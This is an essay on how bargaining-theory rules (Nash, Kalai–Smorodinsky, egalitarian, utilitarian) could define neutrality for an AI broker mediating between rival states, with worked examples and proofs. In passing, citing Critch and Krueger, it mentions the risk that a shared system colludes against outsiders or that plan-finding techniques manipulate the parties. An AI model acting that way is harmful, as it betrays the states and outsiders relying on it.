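# Bargaining solutions as a definition of neutrality for an AI broker between rival states

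## What an AI broker between rival states would do, and how a bargain is modelled

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that any of them could refuse. The mathematician John Nash gave it its modern form in 1950, with a rule that picks one agreement from all those two parties might reach. Later theorists proposed competing rules, and economists have applied such rules to disputes between employers and workers, among other things.

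Here, an AI broker means an AI system that serves two or more rival states at once and proposes agreements to them. It cannot enforce its proposals unless the states give it that power. Each state will want some assurance that the proposals do not favour its rivals, so the obvious demand is that the broker be neutral. Bargaining theory is relevant to this demand because its rules are exact enough for a machine to compute, though using them in an AI broker would be new.

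### Why rivals might share one system

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. The system would have to compromise wherever the nations' wishes conflict. Critch saw little hope of finding an ethical principle that everyone would accept at once. If the nations cannot agree on what the system should do, each can build its own, which could start an arms race in military AI and leave both with less time to check that their systems are safe.

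Critch argues that the question of whose values a shared system should serve matters only if both nations prefer sharing to going alone, because otherwise nobody builds the shared system. Critch also treats difficult bargaining as a danger, because it makes the parties more likely to give up and fall back on separate machines. A broker's proposal must therefore leave each state at least as well off as it would be if it walked away, however fair the terms look.

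Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, built a research agenda around this and related cases. They expect pressure to race to ease if competitors can steer a single system together, for example by giving it the beliefs and values of each. They also think sharing a system would improve safety. A catastrophe would hurt both states, so both would want the system to avoid one, and each could restrain gambles that only the other would take. The risks they identify include collusion against outsiders, groupthink, and a dependence so close that if one partner fails, the other does too. These arguments about incentives explain why states might want to share a system, but they are not evidence that states would do so.

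### Facilitator, mediator, arbitrator

A third party helping two states can decide more or less on their behalf. A facilitator improves the conversation but proposes no terms. Critch and Krueger describe roughly this kind of service for disagreements about facts. For example, two AI development teams might each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted system might help them agree in advance on who would probably win a race. They could then merge their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

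Some theory supports this hope. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs, and who have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, must hold the same estimate. Scott Aaronson later gave a procedure that brings the estimates of ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs within ε of each other after they exchange about 1/ε² bits, or about 100 bits when ε is 0.1. These results don't apply when the starting beliefs differ, as they usually do between rival states.

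A mediator goes further and proposes terms, which either side may refuse. Critch and Krueger's agenda also includes a system like this, which looks for plans that all parties can accept even though their beliefs or values still differ. The system works better if the parties confide in it, so Critch and Krueger suggest letting each party share information with it privately, under rules that ensure no party regrets sharing honestly. They also warn that techniques for finding acceptable plans could be used to manipulate the people who have to accept them.

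An arbitrator makes binding decisions. Critch's jointly owned machine is closer to an arbitrator because, once the nations have agreed on its policy, it acts without consulting them again.

The broker defined above is a mediator, so it must propose one deal out of many possible ones. A facilitator can mostly avoid this choice, while an arbitrator faces it with higher stakes.

All of these roles differ from an arrangement in which every state sends its own AI to bargain, because that arrangement has no broker responsible for being even-handed. DiGiovanni (2026) models it in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Two AI agents tell each other what they demand and what they will do if talks fail, and each may first commit itself, for example to never accepting less than half. If one commits to demanding 50% and the other 70%, both fall back on their outside options, which may include conflict.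 DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will settle on any of the solutions from bargaining theory.

### What states do with AI in late 2026

Governments use AI to negotiate, each for its own side. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists how it helps him prepare. According to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), he said a negotiator can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more. He added that people must always check the output. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) connected the remarks to a peace deal with Ukraine, while the Russian report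 mentions only diplomatic agreements in general. The Ukrainian report also noted that he did not name the models he uses. A broker serving both sides could not help one of them make an agreement reflect its position more without wronging the other.

Other foreign services use AI for more modest tasks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built a searchable archive of speeches and transcripts. American diplomats made chatbots for negotiation training at a six-hour hackathon, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026). Much of AI's appeal is that it can process large amounts of text. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, meant working through 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries, according to a panel covered in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026).

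The tool most like one an AI broker would use is the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. For CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, researchers drew 20 negotiating items from published peace plans for Ukraine, covering territory, security, the economy and justice. Users drag items into a draft agreement and see satisfaction scores for Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, each with a red line marking the minimum that party would accept. The scores rest partly on data from 45 experts who played a negotiation game and on a database of 374 peace agreements and ceasefires, according to The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*. Government negotiators from Ukraine, America and Europe received the model. Russia's scores are outsiders' estimates, not preferences that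 Russia reported to a system it had agreed to use. The red lines also don't determine which of the drafts acceptable to all four parties is even-handed.

No rival states are publicly known to have entrusted a deal to a shared AI broker. There could have been a secret trial, but diplomats' scepticism makes that unlikely. The columnist Karishma Vaswani wrote in The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) that no serious diplomat would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine, and she quoted Balakrishnan: "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." Professional mediators lean the same way. After a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds concluded in *AI and the Future of Mediation* that AI should support work that a human mediator controls. They listed damage to neutrality and confidentiality among the risks.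 There is still time to ask what states should want from an AI broker before they start designing one.

### The bargaining problem

The standard model represents a negotiation as a bargaining problem with two parts. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the two parties could get from an available agreement. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they get if they reach no agreement, which in Critch's scenario means that each nation builds its own machine. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one point from the feasible set of every bargaining problem.

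Some feasible points are wasteful, because another agreement would make one party better off and the other no worse off. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, along which one party can gain only if the other loses.

The payoffs are utilities, which in this theory are only numbers derived from a party's choices among gambles. The utility of a state's worst outcome is set at 0 and that of its best at 1. The utility of an outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the state is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.

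The 0 and the 1 are conventions, like the 0 and the 100 on a Celsius thermometer. Multiplying all of a state's utilities by ten, or adding five to each, gives numbers that describe the same choices. So a utility of 0.7 for one state and 0.5 for another does not show that the first is happier with the deal.

The model leaves out who started the quarrel, who holds legal title and the terms of earlier treaties, except where these change the payoffs or the consequences of failure. Any rule of this kind therefore gives the same answer for two disputes with the same feasible set and disagreement point. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with one consistent set of preferences, although no real government is like that.

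### Two states and one resource

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. States A and B must divide a resource. A gets a share *x*, between 0 and 1, and values it at *x*. B gets the rest, 1 − *x*, and values it at √(1 − *x*). If they make no deal, both get zero.

| A's share *x* | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
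| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The square root represents B's risk aversion, meaning that B prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average result. A certain quarter of the resource is worth √(1/4) = 0.5 to B. A coin toss for all or nothing is also worth 0.5 to B, so B has no preference between the two. A is indifferent to risk, so it would give up the same coin toss only for at least half of the resource.

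Each division of the whole resource gives one point on the Pareto frontier, the curve on which B's utility equals the square root of (1 − A's utility). If the states may also leave part of the resource unused, the feasible set is everything on or below that curve, down to zero for each. Both states get zero if they fail to agree, so both prefer any division that gives each of them something. The disagreement point therefore rules out almost nothing, and the broker has the whole curve to choose from.

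Parties can also agree to let chance decide. Critch assumes that the shared machine can choose at random, once and for all, between two policies. This makes the feasible set convex, because a lottery between two agreements yields expected payoffs on the straight line between them. In the example, the curve already bulges outward, so lotteries add nothing to the set. A coin toss for the whole resource gives each state an expected utility of 0.5, whereas an equal split gives A 0.5 and B 0.71.

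### Why "be neutral" is not yet an instruction

Suppose a programmer tells the broker to be neutral between A and B. The coin toss treats the two states identically, but B could do better under another arrangement without A doing worse. The equal split gives each state half of the resource, but A gets 50% of the utility it would get from the whole, while B gets 71%. One could call this split even-handed because the shares are equal, or tilted toward B because B gets more of its possible benefit. The programmer has not specified which quantity the broker should equalise, or whether it should equalise anything.

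Telling the broker to avoid waste only narrows its choice to the frontier. Critch proved that, once parties may randomise, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities for some pair of weights. (His main theorem concerns how the weights must shift over time when the parties hold different beliefs.) Efficiency does not fix the weights, and in the example a small change in them greatly changes the division. With a weight of 0.40 on A's utility and 0.60 on B's, the best division gives A about 44% of the resource. Raising A's weight to 0.45 increases its share to about 63%. Equal weights are not clearly neutral, because doubling B's utility numbers would describe its preferences just as well but make equal weights select a different division.

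The programmer might settle for regulating the broker's conduct and tell it to treat both sides alike at every step, which can at least be tested. In July 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) published a study of the advice that six leading language models gave on conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. IFIT's *innovations in peace negotiations and conflict resolution* reports that two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten points of good practice and found that the models skipped basic due diligence. Those models are now well out of date, but the method still works because mediators broadly agree on what due diligence is. They have no such shared standard for the terms of a deal, which the broker must still propose however fairly it conducts the talks.

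In the example, A and B agree on what they are dividing, but states in real talks can disagree even about that. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that at the first American–Chinese dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A broker there would have favoured one side's idea of what the meeting was for as soon as it wrote down the feasible set.

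Once the parties have settled the feasible set and the disagreement point, bargaining theory can define "neutral" with a formula. The four main candidates are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which do not all give A the same share.

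## Four rules for choosing a deal

In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are the utilities that an agreement gives to states A and B, and (*a*₀, *b*₀) is the disagreement point. The ideal point (*a*₁, *b*₁) combines the highest utility each state could get from any agreement the other would still accept. In the divided-resource example, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1).

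| Rule | Agreement it selects | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product (*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The efficient agreement at which (*a* − *a*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀) = (*b* − *b*₀)/(*b*₁ − *b*₀) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | The efficient agreement at which *a* − *a*₀ = *b* − *b*₀ | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
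| Utilitarian | The largest sum *a* + *b* | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

The Nash solution is limited to agreements that leave neither state below its disagreement payoff. In the example it maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 2/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both require *x* = √(1 − *x*), or *x*² + *x* = 1, whose positive root is about 0.618. They coincide here only because each state's largest possible gain is 1, so equal gains are also equal fractions. The utilitarian solution maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*), which peaks at 1.25 when *x* = 3/4. At that point, moving a little more of the resource to A would add as much to A's utility as it took from B's.

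All four rules give more than half to A, the state that is indifferent to risk. The gap between the lowest and highest share is 13% of the resource.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, solves the same equations for a different dispute. The European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the tariff the country will charge on European goods. The tariff is 1/3 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, equal to B's share of the resource under each.

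Kıbrıs also distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will agree on and using it to recommend an agreement, as an arbitrator might. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out what two highly rational bargainers should expect if they have equal skill and know each other's preferences fully. He listed state trading between two nations among the applications. A broker would use the rule to recommend an agreement, so each assumption needs to be re-examined, because one that describes skilled bargainers well may still be a poor standard of fairness.

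### Six requirements

Theorists usually defend a rule by showing that it satisfies certain axioms, which are general requirements that a good rule should meet. The strongest defense is a proof that only one rule satisfies every axiom on a list. Six axioms matter most for comparing the four rules.

| Requirement | Meaning | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
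| Efficiency | No other agreement would help one party without hurting the other. | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Symmetry | Parties in interchangeable positions get equal payoffs. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if ties are split evenly |
| Scale invariance | Changing the zero or unit of one party's utility leaves the chosen agreement unchanged. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing agreements that the rule did not choose leaves its choice unchanged. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
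| Monotonicity | Adding new agreements makes neither party worse off. | No | In part | Yes | No |
| Disagreement guarantee | Neither party gets less than it would without a deal. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"Weakly" means that no available agreement would make both parties better off than the egalitarian solution does, but one might help one party without hurting the other. "In part" means that under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding new possible agreements never makes a party worse off as long as the other party's ideal payoff stays the same.

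No rule could have "yes" in every row, because only the Nash solution satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is not monotonic. A broker's designers therefore have to give up at least one of these properties.

### Why Nash's requirements leave only the product

Nash's proof is short and can be followed using the running example, where the Nash solution is the payoff pair (0.667, 0.577). Because the units of utility are arbitrary, we can multiply A's utilities by 1.5 and B's by √3. This moves the solution to (1, 1), where the product of the payoffs is 1.

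In these units, no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. If one did, the states could hold a lottery between that pair and (1, 1). With a high enough chance of (1, 1), the product of their expected payoffs would be above 1. That is impossible, because (1, 1) has the largest product of any feasible pair.

Next, we enclose the feasible set in a larger set that is symmetric between the two states and whose frontier is the line *a* + *b* = 2. There, symmetry requires equal payoffs and efficiency requires a point on the line, so the choice is (1, 1). When we remove the added options, (1, 1) is still available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the choice. Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units, where A's share is 2/3. The same steps work for any convex feasible set, so no other rule can meet all four requirements.

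If the designers drop symmetry, they are left with a family of weighted Nash solutions, which raise each party's gain to a power representing its bargaining strength and then maximise the product. Symmetry therefore makes the rule even-handed. Nash justified symmetry by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, so each change counts as a percentage of what that party already gains. At the Nash solution, any small change that raised one state's gain by 1% would lower the other's by at least 1%. In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, swap possessions. Bill's ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but in the Nash solution Bill gives it up. If Bill kept it, the rest of the swap would bring Bill a gain of 14 and Jack 4. Handing it over changes the gains to 12 and 5. Jack's gain rises by a quarter while Bill's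 falls by a seventh, so the product rises from 56 to 60. The sum falls from 18 to 17, so the utilitarian solution would leave the ball with Bill.

This makes the Nash solution a compromise between maximising the total and equalising the gains. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of that claim and proves that the compromise leans toward maximising the total. It does not lean that way in every case. In the running example, A's Nash share of 0.667 is closer to the egalitarian 0.618 than to the utilitarian 0.75.

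Critics attack independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other requirement. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) reports that Nash voiced misgivings about it in 1953. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can weaken one party's position more than the other's, which seems to call for an adjustment. Thomson calls the requirement "contraction independence" because the usual name assumes that the removed options are irrelevant.

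The problem is easiest to see when options are added. Suppose the available deals give payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2/3, 2/3), and the states can also choose by lottery among them. The Nash solution is (2/3, 2/3). Then the broker discovers a new deal worth (1/2, 1), which becomes the Nash solution. A's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although A has lost no option and neither state's ideal payoff has changed. Finding new deals is a large part of a mediator's job, and under this rule A could have a reason to obstruct the search.

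Nash defended the requirement as follows. Suppose both parties accept a deal as fair when many others are available. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, since they weren't going to choose those anyway. After that promise, they have fewer deals to choose from but still choose the same one. The argument is good if fairness depends only on the deal itself, but weaker if it also depends on what each side gave up to reach the deal.

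Models of haggling also support the Nash solution. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. As the parties become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. Two very patient states could therefore expect about the same result from direct talks, and neither would gain much by leaving the broker. That helps explain why they might accept the rule, though it does not make the result fair.

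Another problem is that Nash's axioms lead to one deal if the parties count gains from the disagreement point and to another if they count sacrifices from the ideal point, as Nalebuff (2019) found in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*. Nalebuff looks for solutions that are the same either way. When the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), all such solutions lie between the utilitarian solution and the point of equal gains. In the running example, the range is 0.618 to 0.75, which contains A's Nash share.

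### Equal progress toward the best outcome

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one rule. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a form of monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party must not end up with less when new agreements become available and the other party's ideal payoff does not change.

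Their proof resembles Nash's but goes from a small problem to a large one, rather than the reverse. They choose units so that each party's ideal payoff is 1 and its disagreement payoff is 0. The frontier then has one point with equal payoffs, which is (0.618, 0.618) in the running example. They start with a reduced problem containing only that point, (1, 0), (0, 1), the disagreement point and lotteries among these. This problem is symmetric, so the equal point must be the choice. They then restore the missing agreements. The ideal payoffs stay at 1, so neither party may lose, and because the equal point is on the frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses. The choice therefore stays the same.

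Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a deal is even-handed if each state covers the same fraction of the distance from no deal to its best possible deal. When the broker discovers the deal worth (1/2, 1), the solution remains at (2/3, 2/3), so A does not lose from the search. But B gains nothing from the discovery, even though the new deal would raise B's payoff by half and lower A's by a quarter.

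Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, proved that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions never differ by more than they do in this example. He scaled every problem to have a disagreement point of (0, 0) and an ideal point of (1, 1), and showed that the straight-line distance between the two solutions is at most √5/6, or about 0.37. Steinerberger interprets the extreme case as one in which B has a large advantage, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores and the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises. The bound gives the states limited reassurance, because payoffs of 0.5 and 0.667 could represent very different settlements.

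A critic can object that the ideal point consists of two deals that nobody expects to sign. In the running example, A and B would each ideally take the whole resource. It seems odd for such unlikely outcomes to set the terms of a realistic compromise, and a change in one of them changes the chosen deal even if the original deal is still available.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, rejects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for other reasons but defends its reference point. Although the parties' raw utilities have no common unit, Peitler argues that one can meaningfully compare how close each party comes to its own best outcome. On this view, the extreme deals only mark the ends of each party's scale. The defence works if the ideal payoffs are facts about the dispute, but it is less convincing if a state can stretch its scale by inventing a more extreme deal.

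### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution comes from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Kıbrıs proves a version of Kalai's theorem in which it is the only rule that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, full monotonicity, and independence from where each party's utility scale has its zero. Full monotonicity means that making a new agreement possible never leaves a party worse off, even if it raises the other party's ideal payoff. The proof follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky pattern, starting from a small symmetric problem and adding the missing agreements.

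Under this rule, a deal is even-handed if both states gain equally from it. The rule compares the states' gains over the disagreement point and does not correct for differences in their starting positions. For this reason, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fairness in machine learning as a bargaining problem among groups, distinguishes the rule from a Rawlsian one. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the utility of whichever party ends up with the least, so it would also try to make up for a poor starting position.

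The egalitarian solution suits talks that proceed in stages. It has a property, included in Thomson's survey, that Kalai called "step-by-step negotiations". If the states first bargain over only some of the possible agreements, then use the result as their new disagreement point when they bargain over all of them, they reach the same agreement as if they had considered everything at once. Each stage gives the states equal gains, so the order of the stages does not matter.

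These advantages depend on a common unit of utility. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) contrasts the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which treat utilities as amounts of something real, such as willingness to pay, with the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which treat them as numbers that cannot be compared across parties.

Even with a common unit, equality can require one state to give up a large gain to spare the other a small loss. Suppose one deal is worth 1 to each state and another is worth 100 to A and 0.9 to B. The egalitarian solution is the first deal, so A gives up 99 units to spare B a loss of 0.1. A defender can reply that A should compensate B for accepting the deal A prefers. If A can transfer benefits to B without loss, the states can sign the second deal and split its total of 100.9 equally, so each gets 50.45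 and no total benefit is sacrificed for equality.

Nash similarly concluded that his solution gives both parties the same profit if each party's utility rises in proportion to the money it receives and money can change hands freely. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions do too, and the utilitarian solution permits the same division because every way of sharing the largest total has the same sum. So the four rules disagree only where the parties cannot freely compensate each other. Rival states often cannot, since there may be no payment that makes up for a lost naval base.

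The egalitarian solution can also waste benefits. If A can gain at most 0.3 while B could gain as much as 1 without reducing A's gain, the solution gives each 0.3. Letting B take the remainder once A can gain no more would give (0.3, 1), but this modified rule violates full monotonicity. If a new deal worth (1, 0) became available, along with lotteries between it and (0.3, 1), the rule would give each about 0.59, so B's gain would fall from 1.

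### The largest total

The utilitarian solution counts a unit of benefit the same whichever state receives it. This is one way to treat the states' interests evenly, but it does not require the states to benefit equally.

The best-known argument for the utilitarian solution comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In a passage reproduced in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he argues that a rational person with an equal chance of ending up in any individual's place would prefer the arrangement with the highest average utility. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B in the running example would expect 0.625 from the utilitarian solution, 0.622 from the Nash solution, 0.618 from the other two and 0.604 from an equal split of the resource. The differences are small here. Unlike the person Harsanyi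 imagines, a real government already knows which state it represents.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, gave another derivation of the utilitarian rule. Suppose two states dispute a stretch of seabed, and a survey next year will show whether it contains gas. They can sign a plan now that covers both results, or wait for the survey and then apply their bargaining rule. Myerson's linearity condition requires each state to expect the same utility either way. He proved that an efficient rule with this property must be utilitarian. Efficiency and linearity allow the rule to weight one state's utility more heavily, but adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

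Myerson also considered a weaker condition, concavity, under which no state can expect to lose by settling early. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives together. The Nash solution satisfies efficiency and independence, so it must violate concavity. A state can therefore sometimes do better under the Nash solution by delaying a deal until the uncertainty is gone, which is a practical drawback for a broker because the delay may be dangerous.

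A more serious drawback of the utilitarian solution is that its formula does not include the disagreement point. If the running example were changed so that B could get 0.6 without a deal, the largest sum would still be at *x* = 3/4, where B gets only 0.5. B would refuse, and a broker that cannot enforce its proposals would achieve nothing.

Kıbrıs notes that one can fix this by choosing the largest sum only among agreements that leave no party below its disagreement payoff. In the changed example, A's share then falls to 0.64 and B's utility is exactly 0.6. B is now indifferent between accepting and refusing, because A gets the whole benefit of the deal.

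Steinerberger shows that the problem can be extreme even when the disagreement point is zero for both states. In the example, the states can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.01) or any lottery among these. The utilitarian solution is (1, 0.01) because its total is one hundredth higher than that of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so A gets its highest possible payoff and B gets almost nothing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each state about half. Steinerberger connects the case to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would sacrifice everyone to it.

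A utilitarian can answer that B may be favoured next time, so over many disputes both states do better if they always maximise the total. This is a reasonable bet for two states that trade peacefully for decades, but a poor one for rivals if the loser of one dispute may be too weak to benefit from the next, or if the same state keeps having the slight advantage.

### The charge against coin tosses

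Peitler raises a different objection to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two parties. Under both rules, the arbitrator should toss a coin, because each party then has an expected utility of 0.5. Nash accepted this, writing that a fair bargain might consist of using a chance method to decide who gains.

Peitler objects that no rational individual chooses this way. In standard decision theory, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible results, so a coin toss between "A gets the item" and "B gets the item" cannot be better than both. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss therefore breaks the rules of rational choice that the theory applies to the parties.

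Peitler turns this into two axioms. If a deal is among the best when lotteries are impossible, it must remain among the best when lotteries are possible. If two deals are both among the best, any lottery between them must be too. Peitler adds efficiency, a weak form of symmetry, scale invariance, and a weakened independence axiom, which applies only when removing options leaves each party's best possible payoff unchanged.

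The only rule that meets all six is the relative utilitarian solution. It rescales each party's utility so that the disagreement payoff is 0 and the best payoff is 1, and then maximises the sum:

(*a* − *a*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b* − *b*₀)/(*b*₁ − *b*₀)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes these two fractions equal. Peitler considers only agreements that give each party at least its disagreement payoff, so the rule keeps that guarantee. The rescaling makes the rule scale invariant. In the running example, the utilities already range from 0 to 1, so A gets 0.75, as under the ordinary utilitarian solution.

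The proof for two parties is about as short as Nash's. After rescaling, take a problem whose only efficient deals are (1, *k*) and (*k*, 1), for some *k* between 0 and 1. By symmetry, both are best. When lotteries are allowed, both deals stay best, and every lottery between them is also best. Together they form the line on which payoffs add up to 1 + *k*. Any other rescaled problem fits inside one of these problems and touches its line. By the weakened independence axiom, the best deals in that problem are the points on the line, which have the largest sum of payoffs.

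Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* also supports the rule. Pivato argues that it ranks highest under any ordering of solutions that meets certain conditions of fairness and consistency, and shows that, under some conditions, it offers each person the highest expected utility of any rule unaffected by rescaling.

Many people will still feel that a coin toss is fairer than giving the item to one side. Peitler suggests this feeling has other sources: people may value being treated alike in public, a coin is a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from rewarding a favourite. To set these reasons aside, Peitler imagines parties who care only about the result, an unbiased arbitrator who does not know who they are, and a randomising device that may destroy the item. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the arbitrator should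 use the device even if it destroys the item 99% of the time, because each party still has a small and equal chance of getting it. Under the relative utilitarian solution, the arbitrator should accept no risk of destroying the item.

The thought experiment is a strong argument against sacrificing a lot for equal chances. The case for dropping the two older rules is weaker. Peitler acknowledges that the axiom about introducing lotteries has no effect if the feasible set is already convex, and Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed that it is. The feasible set in the running example is convex, and none of the four rules recommends a lottery there. Some theorists also deny that a fair decision for a group has to follow the same rules as one person's choice among gambles, because those rules give no value to equal chances.

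The assumption of an unbiased arbitrator also matters more here than in Peitler's setting. Rival states want an explicit rule partly because they cannot take the broker's impartiality for granted. A public coin toss would protect them against hidden favouritism, and Peitler accepts such protection as a rational reason for using one.

The relative utilitarian solution also has the slight utility monster problem, since in Steinerberger's example it selects (1, 0.01), just as the ordinary utilitarian solution does. Peitler is not troubled by one-sided results and cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But those arbitrators issue binding decisions. A state that receives nothing from a broker's proposal can decline it, and a state that loses a coin toss can refuse to honour the result unless someone enforces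 it.

Peitler also designed a procedure for an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities. Each party proposes a deal and gives a number for every party to show how close the deal comes to that party's best outcome. If two proposals differ, the one with the higher total goes to a test. Each party in turn either accepts the deal or takes a gamble, which gives it its favourite outcome with a probability equal to its number in the proposal and otherwise leaves everyone without a deal. If a number is too high, the party it describes will prefer the gamble, so a proposer gains nothing by exaggerating the value of a deal. The procedure works only if the parties know each other's preferences and somebody can make them honour the gamble.

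## Comparing one state's gains with another's

The egalitarian rule equalizes A's and B's gains, and the utilitarian rule adds them together. Both therefore need a unit in which one point of benefit to A equals one point to B. Utilities built from choices among gambles have no such unit. Economists call this kind of comparison an interpersonal comparison of utility. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, already saw the difficulty, writing that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

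### Doubling B's numbers

In the running example, B values its share at √(1 − *x*). The function 2√(1 − *x*) describes the same preferences, but using it changes the deal that two of the four rules select.

| Rule | A's share when B's utility is √(1 − *x*) | A's share when B's utility is 2√(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |
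| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0 |

Doubling B's numbers doubles the Nash product at every division, so the same division still has the largest product. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B's gain and its largest possible gain both double, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

The egalitarian solution now requires *x* = 2√(1 − *x*), or *x*² + 4*x* − 4 = 0, whose positive root is 0.828. B needs less of the resource to match A's gain. Under the utilitarian solution, moving a little more of the resource to A lowers B's utility by 1/√(1 − *x*) per unit and raises A's by 1. B's loss is never smaller than A's gain, so the sum is largest at *x* = 0, where B takes everything. Larger utility numbers therefore reduce B's share under the egalitarian solution and increase it under the utilitarian one.

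Theorists who agree that gains should be equal have disagreed about the unit for measuring them. In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite considered two musicians in neighbouring flats who spoil each other's evenings by playing at the same time. Vanderschraaf (2018) reworks the case in *Learning Bargaining Conventions* and notes that Braithwaite and Howard Raiffa both equalised gains but scaled the payoffs differently. With Vanderschraaf's payoffs, the musician in the weaker position gets about 30% of the playing time on Raiffa's scale and 37% on Braithwaite's. The Nash solution, which needs no common scale, gives the same musician 7%.

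### Whose utility a state has

Someone has to decide whose preferences A's and B's utilities represent before converting one into the other. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) models a machine that serves several principals, which may be states, and gives each principal one utility function. But a state has a government and a population, and a dispute over land or water also affects people who are not yet born.

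The choice among them can change the deal under every rule. B's square-root utility might reflect the caution of a leader who would lose office after coming home with nothing. If B's people instead value the resource in proportion to their share, their utility is 1 − *x*. With that utility, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all divide the resource equally, and A's Nash share would drop from 0.667 to 0.5.

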